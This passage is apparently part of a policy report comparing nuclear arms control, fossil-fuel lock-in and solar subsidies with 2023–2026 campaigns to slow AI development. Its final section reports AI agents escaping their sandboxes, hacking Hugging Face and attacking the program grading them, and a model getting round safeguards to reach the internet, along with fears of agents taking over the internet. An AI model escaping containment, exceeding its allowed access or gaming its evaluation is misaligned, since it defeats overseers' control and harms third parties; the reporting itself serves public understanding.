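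The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspection: the United States wanted seven visits a year to suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. The treaty covered the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, so it avoided the inspection problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan.

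Lawrence Wittner, whose three-volume *The Struggle Against the Bomb* is the fullest history of the protests, gives them much of the credit. He shows that officials in the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations worried constantly about public opinion on testing. Norman Cousins, who helped lead the American campaign group SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling with moving the president towards a ban.

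Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), explains the treaty mainly through Germany. Moscow wanted assurance that West Germany would never get the bomb, and West Germany's signature on a test ban helped provide it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Trachtenberg's account better explains why the governments wanted a settlement in 1963, when the wave of protest was already a few years old, while Wittner's better explains why testing was on the agenda at all and why Kennedy could expect the Senate to approve a treaty, which it did by 80 votes to 19.

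Success then weakened the movement. With the fallout gone, most people lost interest, SANE shrank, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The American ban on CFC aerosols may have weakened public pressure in a similar way. A ban on all tests took another 33 years to negotiate, and the resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. Even so, governments largely stopped testing. They set off 178 nuclear explosions in 1962, the peak year, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea announced any.

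### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. There are nine today.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is one reason. It recognised five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise from the five to pursue disarmament. The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Summerscales describes the agency as a weaker version of the authority proposed in 1946, one that oversees nuclear material but doesn't own it. This early step helped the later one, because the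 treaty's drafters could assign inspections to an agency that already had staff and procedures. But the programme that produced the IAEA also spread reactor technology, and Summerscales counts India and Pakistan among the countries that later used civilian help to pursue weapons.

Protest mattered less here. The mass movement had faded by the mid-1960s, and the two superpowers had an obvious interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) argues that Washington worked against their spread for decades with security guarantees, threats and sanctions as well as treaties. American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, for example. Wittner's best evidence comes from individual countries such as Sweden, which had a serious weapons programme in the 1950s. A domestic campaign against it split the governing party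 and helped to delay a decision until the government gave up the idea. Cost and the hope of American protection also contributed.

Comparing the outcome with Kennedy's forecast exaggerates what these controls achieved. American intelligence agencies distinguished between countries that could build a bomb and the smaller number that probably would, and their estimates were more cautious than the president's. Many governments would have decided against the bomb without any treaty, though the treaty made that decision safer by binding their neighbours.

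### The freeze movement and the arms cuts

Protest returned around 1980, as relations between the superpowers worsened and NATO prepared to station new American missiles in Western Europe. The researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both sides stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her "freeze" was easy to explain, and in 1982 voters approved it in nine of the ten American states that held a ballot on it. That June up to a million people marched in New York. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but no freeze followed. NATO began installing its missiles that November despite enormous demonstrations in Europe, and in 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election in 49 states.

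In December 1987, however, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of land-based missiles. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. They also allowed each other's inspectors to stay permanently outside a missile plant, an intrusion Stalin would never have considered. In 1991 the two countries signed START I, which cut long-range weapons, and withdrew thousands of short-range ones in parallel.

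Wittner credits the movement with much of this. In 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel the NATO missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, which Wittner sees as a response to the protests. Some officials behind the offer expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted six years later, Reagan could hardly withdraw it. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), adds that Western scientists and doctors influenced Soviet policy directly. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group whose lawsuit had revived American CFC rules, got permission to put seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

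John Lewis Gaddis gives the credit mainly to the leaders. In *The Cold War* (2005), he portrays Reagan as a sincere opponent of nuclear weapons who built up American forces to negotiate from strength, and who found a partner in Gorbachev, whose country's economy was failing. Supporters of the NATO missiles add that the West would have had nothing to trade away if the protesters had stopped the deployment. That is a serious objection to the movement's immediate demand, but it is less damaging to Wittner's broader claim that public pressure made Reagan offer a deal and keep offering it.

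The timing of the largest cuts favours Gaddis's account. Most of the fall in warheads came in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the marches had ended. Protest probably helped to open negotiations and shape what governments proposed, but it can't explain why a Soviet leader willing to negotiate came to power in 1985.

### What could be undone

The count in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated to 2026) is a measure of how much control later action recovered.

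| Measure | Earlier figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| All warheads | About 70,300 (1986) | About 12,187 (start of 2026) |
| Warheads in military stockpiles | About 9,604 (a year earlier) | About 9,745 (start of 2026) |
| Nuclear-armed countries | 15 or 20 by 1975, in Kennedy's forecast | Nine |
| Announced nuclear tests per year | 178 (1962) | None (2018 to 2025) |

Governments got rid of 83% of the warheads that existed at the peak, so the arms race could still be reversed after forty years. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them all, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

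No government can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb, and none of the five recognised nuclear powers has come close to giving up its arsenal. Dismantling can be partly reversed, since the United States still stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from warheads it has taken apart. The number of warheads has fallen by 83%, but the worst possible harm has fallen by less, because the remaining warheads could still destroy most of the world's large cities.

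The total number of warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are taking apart warheads they retired earlier. L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the number available for use rose by 141 in a year. China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Britain are probably all adding to their stockpiles. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that publishes its own annual count, expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

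Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study with AI in mind, and one difference they list between AI and nuclear weapons is directly relevant to these warhead numbers. A country that can certainly retaliate after an attack gains little from more warheads, so the superpowers could give up tens of thousands without becoming much less secure. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. Another difference is that private companies develop most AI and have already spread it through the economy, while governments owned the early nuclear programmes and kept them in a few places.

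### Treaties that lapsed

Undoing the agreements behind the cuts proved easier than dismantling the arsenals. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile. Russia revoked its ratification of the comprehensive test ban treaty in 2023.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads under its counting rules. It took effect in 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two presidents used the one extension it allowed, of up to five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, ending inspections and exchanges of data, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. An expiry date makes a mistaken rule easier to abandon, as in the earlier worked example, but it also lets a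 useful rule end when relations are too bad to negotiate a new one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar clause, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, when relations were good. Removing the end date doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last, since the INF Treaty had none but let each party leave at six months' notice.

President Trump turned down an offer from Vladimir Putin to keep observing New START's limits while the two countries worked on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His administration wanted a new agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the two governments were not talking about arms control, according to Kommersant's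 *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association notes that their three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. No negotiations on limits have started. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, and Russia has about 810 long-range warheads in reserve. Both countries could load some of these onto existing missiles much faster than they could agree on a new treaty.

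## Fossil fuels and solar power: lock-in on both sides

Nearly everyone depends on fossil fuels, unlike nuclear warheads, which governments could dismantle by the tens of thousands without disrupting daily life. Climate policy is the best-measured case of delay making a harmful technology harder to give up. It also includes a clear success for early policy, the fall in the price of solar power, and a recent disappointment, an American climate law that its beneficiaries protected less than its supporters had expected.

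### How fossil fuels became entrenched

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that industrial economies keep burning fossil fuels, even though the damage is known and affordable alternatives exist, because their technologies and institutions developed around each other. He called this carbon lock-in and described it as persistent but not permanent. In one of his examples, the car, the petrol engine looked like the least promising power source in 1885 because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was a very cheap by-product of making kerosene, and steam cars lost their water supply when towns closed their horse troughs. Mass production made petrol cars cheaper still, and roads, service stations and public agencies grew up to serve them.

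Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, divide it into three parts: equipment, institutions and habits.

Equipment causes lock-in because its owners can't get back what they spent on building it. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, half of which pays for construction, and electricity from a new wind farm costs $60. The wind farm is cheaper before either is built, but once the coal plant exists, closing it saves only the other $35, so switching to wind costs an extra $25 per megawatt-hour. A coal plant emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) per megawatt-hour, so replacing it would now take a carbon price of about $28 per tonne. These figures are invented, but one assessment that Seto and colleagues review put the carbon price needed at up to $100 per tonne for coal plants and over $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars.

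Institutions add to this because companies that profit from fossil fuels spend some of the profit defending rules that favour them. Owners of pipelines and refineries also defend these rules because their equipment has no other use. Habits are the third part of lock-in, since people who have bought a large house far from work need a car and a lot of heating, whatever they think about the climate.

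People would burn too much fossil fuel even without lock-in, because they don't pay for the damage. Economists also disagreed about whether the alternatives were as affordable as Unruh believed. He cited engineering studies that kept finding ways to save both energy and money, including a British one that found a possible 20% saving in 1980 and another that found a further 20% in 1990. Economists who assumed efficient markets replied that such savings must have hidden costs, or firms would already have made them. Liebowitz and Margolis had the same dispute with David over the typewriter keyboard. The sceptics' position was reasonable in 2000, but it has weakened as wind and solar power have become cheap.

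### Committed emissions

Committed emissions are the CO2 that existing power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings will release if people run them for their normal lifetimes. Seto and colleagues report estimates that every 6 gigawatts of new coal plants add about a billion tonnes to committed emissions.

*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much CO2 the energy infrastructure operating in 2018 would emit over the rest of its life. The total is 658 billion tonnes if power plants last 40 years and cars 15. Power plants that companies had proposed but not finished would add 188 billion. Existing infrastructure alone would therefore exceed the remaining carbon budget of 420 to 580 billion tonnes, which is how much people could still emit with a 50 to 66% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.

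"Committed" is slightly misleading, because owners can close a plant early. The total falls to 226 billion tonnes if plants have short lifetimes and low use, and rises to 1,479 billion if they have long lifetimes and heavy use. The total also depends on the plants' ages. The average coal plant in the United States was nearly 40 years old and close to retirement, while the average one in China was 11.

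Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's power and industrial equipment was worth about $5 trillion and would emit 519 billion tonnes of CO2 over the rest of its normal life. That is roughly $10 of equipment per tonne, compared with over $200 for transport. Writing off power plants would therefore cost little compared with most estimates of the damage from a tonne of CO2, although building replacements would cost much more. This suggests that sunk costs explain less of the delay in the power sector than politics does.

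The budget has since shrunk to 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of current emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The newest estimate of committed emissions comes from the campaign group Oil Change International. Its *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) calculates that the oil and gas fields and coal mines companies have already developed would release 897 billion tonnes, against a budget it puts at 130 billion. The estimate counts fields and mines instead of plants and vehicles, a method that Trout, Muttitt and colleagues introduced in *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C*. This total can't be added to the one for plants and vehicles, because that would count the same carbon twice, once at the mine and again at the power plant.

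The UN Environment Programme now considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C inevitable after decades of insufficient action, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports.

### What delay costs

One effect of delay is that emissions must then fall faster. If emissions fall to zero in a straight line, the total released is half the starting rate multiplied by the number of years. At the current 43 billion tonnes a year, a budget of 500 billion tonnes, the middle of the 2018 range, allows about 23 years to reach zero. A budget of 150 billion allows seven. Eight years of roughly level emissions have therefore shortened the time available by 16 years, or two years for every year of waiting.

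In 2014 the White House Council of Economic Advisers combined 16 modelling studies that compared the cost of reaching the same climate target with and without a late start. It found that each decade of delay raised the cost by about 40% on average. This may be too low, because the average leaves out cases where the target had become impossible. It also assumes that governments still meet the target. In practice they may miss it, in which case the cost of delay is the damage from extra warming.

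The best-known argument for delaying most emissions cuts came from Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds in *Nature* in 1996. They thought later cuts could cost less because old equipment would wear out anyway and better technology would arrive, but they did not recommend doing nothing in the meantime. Seto and colleagues report a growing consensus that delay costs more.

*Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants and the Cost of Delay* (Rhoden, 2026) models the closure decisions of the owners of 850 plants in 32 countries. Every five years from 2025 to 2045, each owner sees a carbon price of €40, €80 or €120 per tonne and decides whether to keep running or close for good. An owner who closes can't reopen if the price falls, so owners do better to tolerate some losses and wait. Here the option value of waiting keeps polluting plants open. Uncertainty adds about a tenth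 to the carbon price at which owners close, even though the average price stays the same. A government with a believable long-term policy can therefore get the same closures with a lower carbon price.

Rhoden uses a model to recommend when each plant should close, and measures the harm from delay as the extra emissions if every plant keeps running instead. But the recommendations favour closure too readily. Before allowing for ageing and closure costs, the model's inputs imply that gas plants break even at a carbon price of about €39, hard coal at €53 and lignite (brown coal) at €63. All three would therefore lose money at the recent carbon price of about €80, and oil plants would lose money even if carbon cost nothing. Yet many such plants are still open. Every plant in the model earns a flat €80 per megawatt-hour, while real gas and oil plants run mostly when electricity is expensive, and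 some earn fees for standing by. The model also omits the rise in electricity prices that would follow if hundreds of plants closed. Rhoden acknowledges these omissions and calls the model exploratory.

### How solar power became cheap

Solar panels became cheap largely because some people bought them when they were expensive, so the argument for waiting until technology improves is incomplete.

Germany did the most to create that early market. A 1990 law required utilities to buy renewable electricity at a set share of the retail price. A stronger law in 2000 introduced a feed-in tariff that guaranteed owners of solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. All electricity customers shared the cost through their bills. The rate for new installations fell each year, but existing owners kept the rate they started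 with.

Solar capacity in Germany grew from about 0.1 gigawatts in 2000 to about 18 in 2010. Gregory Nemet's history *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) describes how Chinese firms then built huge factories to meet this demand, often using German machinery.

Economists describe the result with a learning rate, the percentage by which the price falls each time the total amount ever produced doubles. For solar modules it has averaged about 20%. At that rate, each doubling multiplies the price by 0.8, so three doublings reduce it to about 51% of its starting level (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Doublings are much easier early on, when the total produced is still small.

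| Approximate world total at the start | Total after three doublings | New panels needed | Share of price left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW (2000) | 8 GW | 7 GW | 51% |
| 40 GW (2010) | 320 GW | 280 GW | 51% |
| 700 GW (2020) | 5,600 GW | 4,900 GW | 51% |

Modules cost around $5 per watt in 2000, so even with no fall in price, the first 7 gigawatts would have cost $35 billion. At the 2010 price of about $2, the 280 gigawatts for the next row would have cost up to $560 billion. A medium-sized country could therefore change the world price in 2000 in a way it couldn't have 20 years later. Similarly, an extra ball in the urn model matters most at the start.

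The learning rate is an average, so actual prices can depart from it. From 2010 to 2020 the world total doubled just over four times, which should have cut the price to about 40% of its 2010 level, but it fell to about 10%. The economist William Nordhaus warned in 2009 that learning curves can overstate the effect of production, because they also include the effect of general technical progress, which grows over the same period. A 2018 study by Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik tried to separate the causes, and attributed about 60% of the fall in module costs since 1980 to policies that expanded the market. That is still a large effect, but it came from the policies of several countries, not only Germany's.

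The German policy also created its own defenders. Staffan Jacobsson and Volkmar Lauber recount in a 2006 history of the law that when the government tried to cut the payments in 1997, metalworkers, farmers and church groups protested alongside the renewables industry, and the attempt narrowly failed. Seto and colleagues point out that the utilities' failure to overturn the policy reassured investors, who then built faster.

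This protection had limits. By 2014 the surcharge had reached 6.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, a heavy charge for poorer households. The government had already sharply cut the rates paid for power from new solar panels in 2012, and Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, went bankrupt that April as Chinese competitors undercut it. Much of the industry that had a stake in the German law disappeared, but solar panels stayed cheap. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. China accounts for half of the emissions avoided through renewables and electric vehicles, according to the Global Carbon Project.

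### The law that was supposed to protect itself

The US Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars, home improvements and factories. No Republican in Congress voted for it. Its supporters hoped that policy feedback would protect it, because most of the new factory investment was going to districts that Republicans represented. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all of the credits. In July 2025, however, all but two House Republicans voted for a tax law that ended many of the credits.

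| Tax credit | Under the 2022 law | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New wind and solar plants | Until at least 2032 | Only if construction starts by 4 July 2026 or the plant is running by the end of 2027 |
| Electric cars | Until the end of 2032 | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and insulation | Until at least the end of 2032 | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Until at least 2032 | Full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033 |
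| Carbon capture | If construction starts by the end of 2032 | Kept, and raised for some uses |
| Factories making clean-energy parts | Shrinking from 2030 | Mostly kept, but wind parts lose it after 2027 |

Operating plants also kept the credits they were already receiving, though new rules restrict many of the surviving credits for projects with links to China.

Feedback therefore had some effect. The House had offered developers 60 days to start construction, but Republican senators, including Charles Grassley of Iowa, a state with a large wind industry, won them a year. The senators also removed a proposed tax on wind and solar projects. However, nuclear power and carbon capture had Republican supporters before 2022, so the survival of their tax credits isn't strong evidence that the law created its own support.

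Scholars had given reasons to doubt the strategy before the repeal. Suzanne Mettler's *The Submerged State* (2011) argues that people who benefit from tax breaks often don't realise the government is helping them, so they don't defend the policy. Leah Stokes, in *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), studied American states that had passed clean-energy laws and then weakened them. She found that utilities and fossil fuel companies often underestimated a law at first and fought back once its effects were clear. New industries could protect a law only if they became strong enough before these companies fought back. Eric Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023) treats backlash as a normal result of policy, especially where parties are polarised.

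All three accounts fit the American case. The law was less than three years old, and many of the factories were still under construction. The form of the benefits probably mattered too. A retired person who loses a pension has less income the next month, but a family that has already bought an electric car loses nothing when the credit ends. Most of the people who would have claimed the credit in 2028 didn't yet know that they would.

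The credits' success also made them a target for cuts. Official estimates in 2022 put the cost of the energy credits at about $270 billion over ten years, but the credits had no cap, and later estimates were at least twice as high. Republicans needed money to extend the 2017 tax cuts, and cutting the credits saved about $500 billion. German politicians could not raise money by cutting feed-in payments, because those payments came from electricity bills, not the budget.

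The repeal had a smaller effect on the world than on the United States. Axios reported in *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) that the International Energy Agency trimmed its forecast for renewables only slightly, citing the change in American policy. Withdrawing the subsidies couldn't make solar panels as expensive as they had been in 2000. But even with cheap panels, wind and solar will probably need sustained policy support to keep growing as fast as they have, according to Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026).

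### Small steps that are hard to reverse

Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore, Steven Bernstein and Graeme Auld proposed in 2012 that governments should design climate policies to create lock-in. They called climate change a "super wicked" problem: time is running out, the people causing the problem are also trying to solve it, no central authority is strong enough to act, and governments keep putting off the costs. Large, sudden reforms tend to provoke a backlash that undoes them, so the four recommend starting with modest policies and asking what would make each one immediately hard to reverse, what would strengthen its support over time, and what would bring in people it doesn't yet cover.

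The German tariff does well by these criteria. The 20-year promise made it hard to take money away from anyone who had already invested, and each new solar roof added a supporter. The Montreal Protocol also started small and drew in more countries. The American law does badly on the first question because Congress cut it back through the same simple-majority budget procedure used to pass it. But the proposal is easier to apply in hindsight. Several laws in Stokes's study also started small, and opponents weakened them before they could grow.

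Making a policy hard to reverse also conflicts with Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct. Seto and colleagues suggest climate policies that last indefinitely, tighten automatically or need a unanimous vote to revoke. But they also warn that many of the decisions behind today's carbon lock-in once looked beneficial, and they want regular reviews. Germany made lasting commitments and could still correct its policy. It fixed the rate for each investor but could lower it for the next one, so it did not have to keep repeating an expensive mistake.

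AI probably has less equipment lock-in than fossil fuels, because its chips go out of date within a few years, while a coal plant can run for 40 or more. But institutions and habits could entrench AI just as firmly once companies have reorganised their work around it and have money to spend on lobbying. The solar case also suggests that some early action can have lasting benefits even if the law behind it is repealed. If governments paid for better ways to test and monitor AI systems, a later legislature could cut the funding, but the methods would still exist and be cheaper to use.

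## Campaigns to slow AI, from the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 slowdown

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and none of them did. In the autumn of 2026 two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, delayed training new models, and the heads of four large AI companies said that development should slow down. In between, campaigners wrote more letters, protested and found allies inside the companies. If early pressure compounds, some of that work should have contributed to the slowdown. But AI also changed enormously in those three and a half years, and its developers may have slowed down for reasons that had little to do with campaigning.

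### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter asked every laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Elon Musk, one of the first to sign, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

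The letter got politicians' attention. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on AI legislation wrote that they disagreed with some of its more alarming statements but shared its main concern, and asked for a world summit. Britain held one at Bletchley Park that November. The letter probably helped bring this about, but ChatGPT had already made AI front-page news, and governments might well have met without the letter.

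In October 2025 the same institute went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Nobody had yet built a superintelligence, so companies could ignore the statement without visibly refusing anything.

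### Protesters and staff

The protest groups were small. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, lobbies politicians and holds lawful demonstrations. Stop AI, an American group, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. No company visibly changed its plans in response.

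Research on other movements suggests that protest can have effects even when its targets ignore it. Andreas Madestam and three colleagues studied the rallies that the Tea Party, an American anti-tax movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain, which was unrelated to local politics, kept people at home in some places and created a kind of natural experiment. The places that stayed dry had bigger rallies and more Republican votes at the 2010 election. Omar Wasow (2020) found that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while protests in which demonstrators turned violent pushed white voters towards the Republicans.

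Disruptive but non-violent tactics have mixed effects. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme tactics such as blocking a motorway made people less supportive of the movement using them, though they also attract more attention. But Markus Ostarek and colleagues found that after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in 2022, people who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of a moderate one, Friends of the Earth. These studies measure public reactions, and AI companies aren't elected, so street protest can probably influence them only through legislators, customers or their own employees.

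Employees have more direct leverage, because a company that loses its best researchers can't easily replace them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025.

Open dissent at the AI laboratories was rare at first. Only thirteen current and former employees signed a 2024 letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. On 28 July 2026, however, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the signatories wanted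 the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter's own page, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and now lists 1,386 signatories.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, so the pressure came only partly from below. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it.

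### The Hugging Face incident and the resignations

Also in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their protected environments, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered this only days later, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opens a lawsuit against the leading developers. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

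Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the two companies announced their incidents about a week apart, and that both paused some tests while they added monitoring and safeguards.

Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI, wrote on X on 8 September that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's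 culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Bengio then urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. That might hurt the companies, but it would also remove the people best placed to press them from inside and to notice when something went wrong.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI development. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that in six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident but more capable could take over the entire internet.

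Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

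Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed the essay within nine hours. Altman also promised to accept embedded evaluators. White also records more doubtful responses in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused the American companies of "fearmongering", and China had no plans to slow down.

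Two AI companies then delayed training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards to reach the internet. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

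According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and moved over 100 employees to safety work. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

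### Would extra time have helped in 2023?

Amodei thinks the campaigners of 2023 were too early. He writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers couldn't study those dangers in them. He compares trying to do so to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models provide a lot of evidence about how alignment succeeds and fails, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

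For technical research, this is a good argument, because a pause in 2023 would have held back the models that researchers needed to study. Gans makes a similar point about harms that appear only once a technology is in use.

The argument is much weaker for institutions. Drafting a law, hiring inspectors and negotiating with China take years, whatever the current models can do. Amodei complains about this himself in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. If governments are that slow, they needed to start well before the models became dangerous. His September plan names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an example of an embedded evaluator. METR's founders began this work in 2022, and an organisation that started from nothing in September 2026 could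 not have sent experienced evaluators into Anthropic that autumn.

But building institutions did not require a pause. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, counts the government AI safety institutes as the main policy success of the two years after ChatGPT's release. They built expertise and met little opposition because they did not restrict anyone. A six-month pause would have been too short to set up an agency and train its staff. The 2023 campaigners were probably right to want governments to start early, but the pause they asked for was a poor way to get that.

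### Did the early warnings cost credibility?

Leicht also makes the best case that early campaigning did harm. To justify restrictions on systems that did not yet exist, advocates had to describe frightening scenarios. They hedged carefully in writing, but politicians remembered only the scenarios, and some came away believing that AI would very soon help people make biological weapons. When early tests found only limited danger from the models of the time, the advocates who had stressed this risk lost credibility, and Leicht compares them to the boy who cried wolf.

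Early rules also impose burdens at once, while their benefits come later and are hard to see. Leicht added that opponents learned to work together during the fights of 2023 and 2024, so they would organise faster next time. Overall, he doubted that these campaigns had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

The events of 2026 don't suggest that the public had stopped listening. One researcher's resignation reached 100 million people, and Berkowitz reports that members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. The 2023 letter also gave no dates for the dangers it described, so it was hard to prove wrong. Advocates who name a year take a larger risk, as Coxon has by warning that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

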